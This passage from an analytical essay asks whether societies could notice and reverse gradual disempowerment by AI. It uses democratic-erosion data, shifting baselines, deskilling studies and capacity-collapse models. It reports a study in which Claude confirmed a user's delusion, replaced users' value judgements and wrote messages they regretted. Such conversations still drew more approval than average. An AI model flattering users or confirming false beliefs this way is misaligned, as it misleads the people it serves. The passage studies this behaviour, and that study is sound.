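None of these harms disabled the institutions that had to correct it. Leaded petrol, for example, did not stop Americans from voting or the Supreme Court from hearing cases. Gradual disempowerment would weaken society's ability to correct it as it progressed, so the erosion of democracy is a closer precedent. A president who takes over the courts and the press becomes harder to remove.

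*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) is the largest systematic study of such reversals. It uses data from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in which thousands of experts rate how democratic each country is. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers matters such as fair elections, free speech and the right to form parties. An episode of autocratization, or movement away from democracy, is a sustained fall of at least 0.10 on this index. It counts as a U-turn if a sustained rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years after the fall ends.

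Between 1900 and 2022, 98 of 204 completed episodes of democratic decline (48%) became U-turns. In 91 of these, the country ended roughly as democratic as before or more so. U-turns have become more common, rising from 42% of episodes before the mid-1990s to 70% since. With data up to 2023, Nord (2025) counts 102 U-turns in 198 episodes (52%), and the share for the last 30 years is 73% in the published version of the study.

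These are surprisingly good results, but three features of the study make them less reassuring about slow harms.

Many of the declines were sudden. The U-turns include Denmark's recovery from German occupation and Turkey's return to elections after a coup in 1980. On average, the score fell for only 2.9 years and took another 6.1 years to recover. In the seven U-turns that left a country clearly less democratic than before, the score had fallen for an average of 5.6 years. This suggests, though from only seven cases, that slower declines are harder to undo.

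The headline percentages also exclude declines that were still going on when researchers stopped counting, and slow declines are more likely than quick ones to be unfinished at that point. At the end of 2022, 40 declines were ongoing. In the worst case, where none of them is reversed, the share reversed since the mid-1990s would drop from 70% to 37% (32 of 86), so the true figure could be well below 70%.

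A U-turn also doesn't have to end in democracy. In 36 of the 68 U-turns that restored roughly the old score, the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end, according to *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025).

Bianchi and colleagues also asked how long the recoveries lasted. They looked only at countries that returned to democracy, and counted a recovery as lasting if the country held its regained level for at least five years. About 82% of recoveries before 1994 lasted. Only two have lasted since, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. They give several reasons why recoveries fail. Officials appointed by the old government block reforms, as judges and a president allied with the previous ruling party did in Poland after 2023. New leaders also come to like the powers they inherited.

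Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) compares the two studies and finds them more consistent than they look. Countries often recover, but since the 1990s the recoveries have seldom lasted. Zambia illustrates both findings. Nord and colleagues begin their study with the opposition's unlikely election victory there in 2021, after years of growing repression. By 2026, V-Dem described Zambia as sliding back towards autocracy under the new government.

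*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) reports that of 25 countries where democracy has gradually eroded under elected governments since 1990, only four have regained their original quality of democracy. This is probably the most relevant figure for slow harms because it excludes invasions and coups. It may improve, since some of the other 21 countries could still recover.

V-Dem's 2025 policy brief *U-turns* also comes close to estimating how long societies have to correct democratic erosion. It reports that about 80% of democracies break down once erosion sets in, and that roughly half of those recover soon afterwards. But no democracy, except possibly Bolivia, has broken down and then regained its former level after a decline of more than ten years. Ten years covers only two or three elections in most countries, and the brief calls reversal after that "close to impossible". Delay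 may not be the whole cause, because a government that survives for ten years may have been stronger from the start.

The newest figures are worse than those in the original study. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were becoming less democratic and 18 more so, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the 18 are reversing an earlier decline. Five of those, including Brazil and Poland, turned around before democracy broke down. Such early reversals were very rare before the 1990s.

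### Which cases people remember

Cherry-picking is a problem for Adams's law too, so we can't use either his list or the European Environment Agency's to estimate how often societies succeed. Adams chose disasters that had not happened, while the agency was looking for late lessons and so collected cases in which people had acted late.

The historical record is biased in two opposite directions. People soon forget disasters that somebody prevented, because there is nothing to commemorate, so societies look worse at correcting harms than they are. But societies that never recovered leave fewer people to describe what went wrong, which makes the overall record look better. Testimony can also be lost within a single society. Smokers who die young can't campaign for higher cigarette taxes later in life, and citizens of a lasting dictatorship may not be free to publish their account of how it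 began.

A society that ignores warnings isn't necessarily careless if many of them are wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* examined 88 supposed false alarms and classified only four as real false alarms, including the American swine flu scare of 1976. This is some evidence that critics overstate how common false alarms are, but the 88 were cases that critics had already singled out, so the sample doesn't show what share of all warnings are wrong.

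The V-Dem data avoid some of these problems because the researchers apply the same rule to every country instead of picking memorable ones. Nobody has compiled similar data on slow harms in general.

### What AI has in common with the quick corrections

Four conditions seem to have helped societies correct slow harms: a measurable signal of the harm, few producers, a cheap substitute, and victims who kept their political power. With so few cases, we can't be sure how much each one mattered.

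Ozone depletion gave the clearest signal, because instruments in Antarctica recorded a loss too large to dispute. Lung cancer, by contrast, usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. AI may be more like the cod fishery, where trawlers' catches stayed high while the stock shrank. Economic growth could be similarly misleading if it stays high while people lose influence over their economy or government. Statisticians can count lost jobs and refused benefit claims, but they have no agreed measure of this influence.

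Having few producers made the CFC negotiations simpler, since one company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. But only a handful of companies made cigarettes and the lead additive too, and those corrections were the slowest. An industry with few companies is easier to regulate, but its companies can also organise against regulation more easily. Unlike the cigarette and lead additive makers, DuPont could expect to profit from selling replacements for its product. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, but firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fall back on. AI also has far more customers than developers, and a correction may have to change how those customers use it.

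AI mostly lacks a cheap substitute. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, and drivers hardly noticed the change to unleaded petrol. The obvious substitute for automated office work is people, but they cost more, and the difference grows as AI gets cheaper. Some remedies don't require replacing the AI, however. A government can tax the profits from automation or guarantee that a person will hear every appeal.

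Of the factors that affect whether societies correct a harm, the victims' political power could change most as AI develops. Thinning ozone threatened voters in the same rich countries that made most of the CFCs, and parents could vote on behalf of children harmed by leaded petrol. Where the harm took away the victims' power, as in the erosion of democracy, lasting recoveries have been rare. People harmed by AI can still vote, sue and organise, and opponents of data centres have done so effectively. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people will lose this power as AI replaces their work, and the 25 eroded democracies will then be a better guide than the ozone layer to how well societies can correct AI harms.

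## Do people notice gradual harm, and do they still want to reverse it?

The first two premises of the optimistic case are that people notice a slow harm and that they want it to stop. These can fail separately. In the invented country, a claimant who has only ever dealt with the software may not know that officials used to reconsider difficult cases, but could learn this from good statistics or an older relative. Another claimant remembers those officials but has come to prefer an instant answer, so more information might not change their mind.

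### The boiling frog

Warnings about slow harm often feature a frog that would jump out of boiling water but stays in cool water that is slowly heated, and dies. Some nineteenth-century experiments seemed to support this. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog without a brain stayed in the water as it warmed, while an intact frog tried to get out at 25°C. But in the 1870s Heinzmann and Fratscher reported that intact frogs also stayed if the heating was slow enough. Fratscher warmed one by 18°C over 2 hours and 16 minutes, and it remained in the water until it stopped breathing.

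Modern biologists reject the boiling-frog story. Frogs control their temperature by moving, and a frog dropped into boiling water would die before it could jump. In 2018, researchers in São Paulo warmed 15 healthy bullfrogs in a dry container. All 15 left, at an average body temperature of about 36°C regardless of the heating rate. The slowest rate was a little faster than Fratscher's, so this didn't quite repeat his experiment. Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, 8 stayed and died.

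Even a true story about frogs would tell us little about voters, who have written records and can talk to people older than themselves.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly offered a better account of why people overlook gradual harm. He observed that fisheries scientists tended to treat the stocks they found at the start of their careers as normal, and measured later losses against them. The next generation started with fewer fish and treated that smaller number as normal, so each generation saw only its own part of the decline. Pauly called this shifting baseline syndrome.

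Other researchers have since looked for the same pattern among fishers, farmers and the general public. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages judged the state of nature. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction (86%), including 22 of the 23 for natural resources such as fish. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers regarded over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did.

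The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size isn't. Soga and Gaston counted results without regard to how large or statistically reliable they were, and they rated the average study 2 out of 5 for quality. Many of the studies also measured how much change people reported. A 70-year-old has lived through more change than a 25-year-old, so their answers can differ even if both are accurate. Some older people may also remember the past as better than it was.

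Generations take decades to replace one another, and AI could do a lot of damage in less time, so it matters whether baselines also shift within one person's memory. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues tested this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts about weather in each county each week and compared the counts with local temperature records going back to 1981. People posted more in unusually cold or hot weeks. But where the same unusual cold had returned every year for more than five years, the extra posts disappeared. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

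Moore and colleagues also estimated people's mood from the words in posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made those posts more negative, even after 5 to 10 years of repeated exposure. People still suffered from temperatures they had stopped remarking on, so people can stop noticing a gradual harm and still want to reverse it. That is somewhat encouraging, because people who still dislike the effects of a change have a motive to act once somebody identifies the cause. However, Twitter users aren't typical of the public, and a person can stop posting about the heat and still worry about the climate.

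A moving baseline also weakens the negative feedback that Jedlička and other optimists rely on. Suppose that in the invented country 40% of appeals against refused claims succeed at first, and the share falls by 2 percentage points a year. By year 10 the share is 20%. Claimants who compare this with the average of two to eight years earlier, 30%, feel a loss of 10 points. By year 15 only 10% succeed, but the remembered average has fallen to 20%, so the felt loss is still 10 points. The real loss has grown from 20 points to 30. If protest depends on the loss people feel, it stops growing while the harm keeps growing.

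Measured against the same baseline, a decline twice as fast would feel twice as large. *Missing the Slow Train* (Olson, 2016) reports an estimate by David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, that many changes slower than about 2–3% a year escape public attention. Global deforestation, at roughly 1% a year, attracted little notice, while American tuition fees and health care costs, which rose more than 6% a year, made headlines. The threshold is one person's rule of thumb, but it is useful for comparing scenarios. Something that shrinks by 2% a year takes about 34 years to halve. To halve in 10 years, it has to shrink by almost 7% a year, well above Rejeski's threshold. Faster versions of gradual disempowerment would therefore leave less time for correction but be easier to notice, provided that somebody was measuring the relevant decline.

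Olson also describes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's view that people react most strongly to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. Structural harm has no culprit, so it seems unlikely to provoke a strong reaction. But people may find someone to blame anyway, such as the head of an AI company, and this could draw public attention to the problem even if the blame is unfair.

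### Turning a trend into an event

Presenting data differently can partly offset the difficulty of noticing slow change. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., 2025) reports experiments with 799 people, in which some participants saw a town's winter temperatures and others saw whether its lake had frozen each year. The idea came from Princeton, New Jersey, where residents missed skating on a lake that had not frozen for several years. The main experiment used a fictional town and gave both records an equally strong trend.

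People who saw the lake record rated climate change's effect on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher than the other group did. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the lake record would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

A follow-up with 398 people suggested that this was because those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and agreed more closely on when it had happened. *Informing the Boiling Frog* calls the shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual.

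The invented country's government could apply this by publishing a list of the regions where an official can still overturn the software's decision, alongside the average length of an appeal. A region's removal from the list would be a newsworthy event. However, Liu and colleagues measured what people perceived, not whether they acted on it. It is also hard to find a yes-or-no event that represents a population's influence over its government.

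### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in the 1980s to criticize theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when others eat the grapes, because it doesn't want any. But it stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them. Preferences that adjust in this way to what is available are called adaptive preferences.

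In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey separates Elster's complaint that adaptive preferences are not autonomous from the objections of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Sen worried that deprived people learn to expect little, and that their contentment then hides the deprivation. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows said the same, though they were among the most neglected people in that society.

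If satisfaction is unreliable, governments need another standard. Sen and Nussbaum propose capability, or what a person is actually able to do and be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum says this partly avoids paternalism, because governments would have to make options available without requiring anyone to use them. The invented country's government would therefore have to keep allowing appeals to a human, even if most claimants said they were happy without them.

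This argument can be taken too far. We all give up ambitions that turn out to be impossible, and someone who learns to enjoy what they can have may be acting sensibly. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. Outsiders can also misjudge other people's lives, and a disabled person who reports being satisfied may be right. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses disability and the worry that overriding people's strongly held preferences calls their rationality into question.

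We can't tell whether people have been harmed just from the fact that they like handing decisions to AI. One test is to offer them human decision-making again on equal terms. If claimants try a hearing with an experienced official and then choose to go back to the software, they don't prefer it just because the hearing was unavailable. But the test works only while there are still experienced officials, which is a reason to run it early.

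### What users think of AI that weakens their judgement

The largest study of whether people give up their own judgement to AI is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes the person's beliefs less accurate, replaces their own value judgements, or leads them to act against their values. Losing a skill isn't enough, so someone who has satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense.

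An AI model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to do these things, on a scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, although that is a lenient test on a scale with four levels. Anthropic published the rates for severe cases:

| Potential effect | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
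| Borrowed value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against one's values | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each effect. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for these effects, compared with under 1% of those on software. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

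Users mostly asked for this. They wanted to know what to do, who was right in a quarrel, or exactly what to write to a partner, and they seldom argued with the answer. Sharma and colleagues also applied the same ratings to over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs up.

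Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and later told it "it wasn't me". The drop is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. More worryingly, people who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs up than average. Someone with a mistaken view of their colleagues may take the next odd event as further proof, whereas someone who sends a message they regret can get an angry reply within hours.

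The study can't show whether people gradually stop minding, because it examines each conversation separately rather than following people over time. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this might only reflect a change in who gave ratings. The harms are also private, and someone who lets Claude write their love letters can still vote, strike and go to court.

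### Do people see their own reliance?

Some people clearly notice gradual harm and want to reverse it. Sharma and colleagues found severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, and these users often described it in words such as "I can't think for myself". Some said that they meant to manage alone but kept coming back. But researchers who read conversations can detect reliance only if it shows in what the user writes, so this method will miss many of the people who are unaware of their reliance.

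In a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, 319 people who used AI at work answered questions about particular tasks. Those who trusted the AI more said that they had thought less critically. This is another hint that people can tell when they are making less effort, though they may not know whether they could still do the job alone.

They may be worse at judging what the AI does for them. In early 2025 the research organisation METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. AI made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now long out of date and the sample was small. Still, these were experts doing familiar work, and hours of direct experience did not correct their impression. A person who makes the same kind of mistake about reliance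 would see no reason to cut down. (Whether people measurably lose skills is a separate question.)

### Has the public got used to AI?

If people get used to AI as they do to unusual weather, concern should fall as use spreads. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, it jumped to 52% in 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Meanwhile, the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in mid-2025.

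This is evidence against simple habituation, because almost twice as many people had tried the product and concern had hardly changed. Nor is it evidence that familiarity increases concern, because concern rose all at once, when AI became news, and then levelled off. The calculation about appeals would predict roughly this plateau for people whose baseline moves, but a plateau would also appear if new worries and new benefits cancelled out.

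Surveys by Gallup and Bentley University suggest the opposite. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Most people said it does equal amounts of both. The two questions differ, since somebody can expect as much good as harm and still feel more worried than excited. Neither series alone supports a strong conclusion.

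General poll questions about AI may also miss gradual losses, because a person can worry about deepfakes without noticing that nobody at the benefits office can change a decision. To detect habituation, pollsters would have to ask the same people specific questions year after year, such as whether they expect to reach a human when they appeal and whether they think they should. The 2026 votes against data centres at least show that several years of living with AI had not made Americans indifferent to all of its effects.

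### When people push back

People don't always accept a loss. In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm named the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened "reactance". It can make the lost option more attractive rather than less. After the Miami area banned detergents containing phosphates in the early 1970s, Michael Mazis and colleagues found that shoppers there rated those detergents more highly than shoppers in Tampa, where they were still on sale.

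Jedlička lists reactance among the social mechanisms that could alter or reverse the spread of AI, and it does get little attention in accounts of gradual disempowerment. But reactance requires people to feel that somebody is taking something from them. They are likely to feel this if a government abolishes appeals to a human, or if an employer orders staff to use a system they dislike. The users in Anthropic's study are much less likely to feel it, because they asked Claude to decide for them.

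Reactance may also depend on whether the outcome still seems open. In 2012 Kristin Laurin and colleagues told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who heard that the change was certain viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who heard that it might still fail viewed it less favourably. One experiment on speed limits is weak evidence for a claim about AI. If the pattern holds there, people in the invented country would protest most while some regions still employed caseworkers, and would start to see merits in the software once the last region had switched. Telling people that AI's spread is inevitable could then reduce their wish to stop it, even if the claim were false.

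## Can dependence on AI be undone once it has formed?

A society could notice its dependence on AI, regret it, and still find that going back requires sacrifices no one will make. The fourth premise of the optimistic case, that people can undo the damage, would then be false.

### Why delegation works like a ratchet

In the invented country, delegation is easy to start and hard to reverse. A region can adopt the claims software within weeks but needs years to hire and train caseworkers again, and it must keep paying for the software in the meantime because claims keep arriving. The bill also grows each year as the region connects its payments, fraud checks and budgets to the software's output.

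Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make later ones easier or harder. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur gave four reasons why a technology with an early lead can become hard to replace. It may cost a lot to set up, users get better at it with practice, it is more useful when others use it too, and people adopt it because they expect it to win. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets. Politicians seldom plan beyond the next election, a badly performing institution rarely has a competitor, and the people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change.

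A path-dependent choice can still be reversed. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that if a better technology is worth the cost of switching, somebody can usually make money by arranging the switch. This gives good reason to expect firms to abandon AI that loses them money. The argument is less reassuring about structural harm, because in the invented country the region keeps the savings while the claimants bear the loss.

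### Do doctors lose skills to AI?

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills to AI comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it for only some examinations. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the software and the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

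The study could not establish that AI caused the drop. The two groups of patients differed, although the later group contained more men, which should have raised the rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. Nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

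Workload is another possible cause. Including 734 examinations with AI, the clinics carried out 1,382 in the later period, 74% more than before. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warning that factors other than AI might explain the result. According to Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, also below the earlier 28.4%. Either something else had changed at the clinics, or the doctors had lost enough skill to do worse even with the software's help.

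In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

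A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it altogether. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
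|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had become significantly better or worse by the end. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. The fall in Poland was 31%, so a loss that large probably did not persist in Norway, though the two studies counted different growths.

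Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, and Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, is well placed to compare them. But the Norwegian trial found no loss, so it can't show that doctors recover from one. The software also didn't help the experienced doctors find more growths, and people who get little from a tool may never come to depend on it. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

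### Students and pilots

Students can fail to gain a skill in the first place, which doctors call "never-skilling". In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*). In four 90-minute sessions, pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld answers, or with only their books and notes. They then sat an exam without help.

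| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher than with books | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils mostly asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer and so practised less. Bastani and colleagues think this harmed their learning more than the chatbot's mistakes did, although it gave a correct answer only about half the time. Pupils also didn't realise that they had learned less. The trial tested them straight after each practice period, so it didn't measure whether they later caught up.

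Even a few minutes of AI help can make people do worse once it is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some adults an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had asked for answers, who solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these two groups may partly reflect existing differences between them.

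A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so these people had probably lost the habit of making an effort, and that may return quickly. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found that earlier use of AI did no detectable harm to people's answers once the assistant was gone, and people with less education did slightly better. Habits of use may also be reversible. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial in which people gave up AI for a time. Two weeks after the trial ended, they still reported using it less, although the usage records of 172 participants showed only a small drop that could be due to chance.

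Airline pilots are a better test of long disuse, because many have relied on autopilots for decades. In 2014 the psychologists Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler and their colleagues published tests of airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand and scan their instruments, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the plane's position without a map display. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) puts the share who failed basic tasks of this kind at 38%. Casner's team had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. American regulators now recommend that crews fly manually more often when they aren't busy.

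Together, these studies give fair evidence that people learn less when AI does the thinking, and weak evidence that experienced professionals lose what they already know. They hardly address recovery after years of dependence, which matters most for correction. Researchers have had to rely on models to study it.

### How capacity could collapse

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models a society's ability to solve unfamiliar problems as a stock, *z*, between 0 and 1. People maintain it through exploration, *s*, which means diagnosing problems, trying alternatives and correcting mistakes themselves. AI that supplies answers reduces exploration. In the paper's benchmark case, exploration is 0.85 without AI and falls by 0.60 as the intensity of AI use, *a*, goes from 0 to 1:

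*s = 0.85 − 0.60a*

Capacity then changes at the rate

*4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z.*

The first term is growth through practice. The 4 sets the speed of rebuilding, and the exponent 2, which Battu calls gamma, makes rebuilding much harder when little capacity remains. The second term is decay, which is faster when people explore less.

Capacity holds steady when growth equals decay. Dividing both terms by *z* gives the condition

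*z(1 − z) = (1 − s) / 4s.*

With no AI, *s* is 0.85 and the right-hand side is about 0.044, so two values of *z* satisfy the condition, 0.954 and 0.046. The higher value is stable, so a society there returns to it after a small disturbance. The lower value is a tipping level. Capacity climbs to the high state if it starts above this level and declines towards zero if it starts below.

| AI intensity | Exploration | Tipping level | High steady state |
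|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.046 | 0.954 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.287 | 0.713 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | None | None |

As AI use increases, the high state falls and the tipping level rises until they meet. The left-hand side of the condition peaks at 0.25, when *z* is one half. The right-hand side reaches 0.25 when exploration falls to 0.50, at an AI intensity of about 0.583. Above that intensity, decay exceeds growth at every level of capacity, so the stock falls towards zero however high it started.

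If the society then gives up AI completely, the high state of 0.954 exists again, but capacity returns to it only if it is still above 0.046. Below that level it keeps falling, even though the original cause has gone. This is hysteresis, which differs from slow recovery. Newfoundland's cod began a slow recovery without anyone restocking the sea, but in Battu's low state somebody has to rebuild capacity directly, for example through apprenticeships and protected practice.

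Giving up AI entirely could undo a society's dependence if its capacity was still above the tipping level of 0.046, that is, if it had lost less than about 95% of its capacity. But few societies would give up AI entirely, and one that only reduced its use to 0.5 would need to have kept its capacity above 0.287.

We can work out from this how long society has to correct course if we assume how fast unused capacity fades. If complete disuse would halve capacity in 7 years, then at the maximum intensity of AI use it falls from 0.954 to 0.287 in about 22 years, and to 0.046 in about 51. A partial retreat therefore has to come much earlier than a complete one. At an intensity of 0.6, just past the threshold, capacity takes over 300 years to reach 0.046. The benchmark numbers are illustrations, not estimates, so these times mean little by themselves, but they do show that society can still have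 time to correct course after crossing the threshold.

The model also links lost capacity to path dependence. Switching to a different way of working requires crossing a barrier of retraining, new equipment and coordination, and the chance of success depends on how much capacity remains. A fall in capacity from 0.954 to 0.713 might cut the rate of successful switches by 30% for a small barrier and by 83% for one five times as high. Familiar work can continue as well as ever, so people may not notice the loss until conditions change.

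### Does rebuilding get harder as skills disappear?

The collapse and the hysteresis both depend on gamma being greater than 1. If we set gamma to 1 and keep the rest of the benchmark unchanged, capacity settles at 0.956 without AI, 0.740 at an AI intensity of 0.6, and 0.25 at maximum intensity. People still lose capacity, but there is no tipping level, and a society that gives up AI recovers from any stock of capacity above zero.

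In a society with a gamma of 1, each expert trains the same number of successors, however few experts remain. Suppose the invented country needs 900 caseworkers, and each experienced one can train two recruits in three years. With 300 left, the country gets back to 900 in three years. With 100 left it needs six years, and with 33 left about nine. Every loss of two thirds adds three years to the response time, but the country can still recover through training unless it loses every caseworker.

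Gamma can exceed 1 only if each remaining expert also becomes a less effective teacher as colleagues disappear. Battu argues that this happens because learning depends on mentors, routines and institutional memory that support one another. This seems plausible for complex organisations. If only 33 caseworkers remain, perhaps none understands rare lung diseases, so a recruit can't learn the whole job from them. The assumption is doubtful for one person's skills, because people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, as psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s.

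The model also leaves out trainers from abroad, who could lift a country above the tipping level. They can help only if their own countries have kept the skill, so dependence in every country at once is more dangerous than dependence in one.

No study has measured gamma for work with AI. Battu proposes a suitable experiment, in which teams reach the same level of AI use by different routes and then face an unfamiliar problem without AI. If the route made no difference to their performance, the model would be unnecessary.

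### A rival model

Park and colleagues published a different model in March 2026, in which people delegate more as AI's ability exceeds their own, and lose ability as they delegate. They measure AI's ability as a fraction of an expert's. In their simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 while AI's ability is below 0.80, but drops to 0.162 when AI's ability reaches 0.90. The drop is steepest when AI's ability is about 0.85.

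By the paper's own scoring of professional tests, GPT-4 had already passed the 0.85 threshold in March 2023, with a score of 0.86, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. If the threshold is real, a collapse in people's skills should be under way, though tests overstate what AI can do in practice and skills take time to fade. The 0.85 figure also comes from a simulated population with random variation. In the underlying equations, the state in which people keep their skills remains stable until AI equals human experts.

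Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the predicted threshold. The evidence supports the decay rates less well than they claim. They estimated the rate for medicine from the Polish colonoscopies and the rate for education from the Turkish pupils, who had failed to learn something rather than forgotten it. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. They fitted each rate to a single result, so that result can't also test the model. They did fit mathematics scores from 15 countries well with only three numbers, but many things besides technology affect school results.

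The two models disagree about recovery. Park and colleagues call the dependent state nearly irreversible and say that a decade of delegation could take centuries to undo. But in their equation, learning never quite stops and speeds up as ability returns, so a society that stopped delegating completely would always recover eventually. In Battu's model, a society below the tipping level would not. Park and colleagues' estimate of centuries depends on a very slow learning rate. If the rate they fitted to the school scores is yearly, recovery from zero to half of full ability takes about 350 years. Yet children start school knowing almost no mathematics and learn a good deal of it within ten years.

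Their simulations of prevention are more useful because they test a policy that governments could adopt. With AI at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without it raises long-run capability from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92% improvement that still leaves people with less than a third of full ability. Requiring 40% raises capability to 0.528.

### AI that gives people more practice

AI can also increase exploration, for instance by suggesting rival explanations that the user has to test. In Battu's model this reverses the result, so more AI would make society harder to push into collapse and easier to bring back. If exploration rose by 0.20 over the full range of AI use instead of falling by 0.60, the high state at an intensity of 0.5 would be 0.987 and the tipping level only 0.013.

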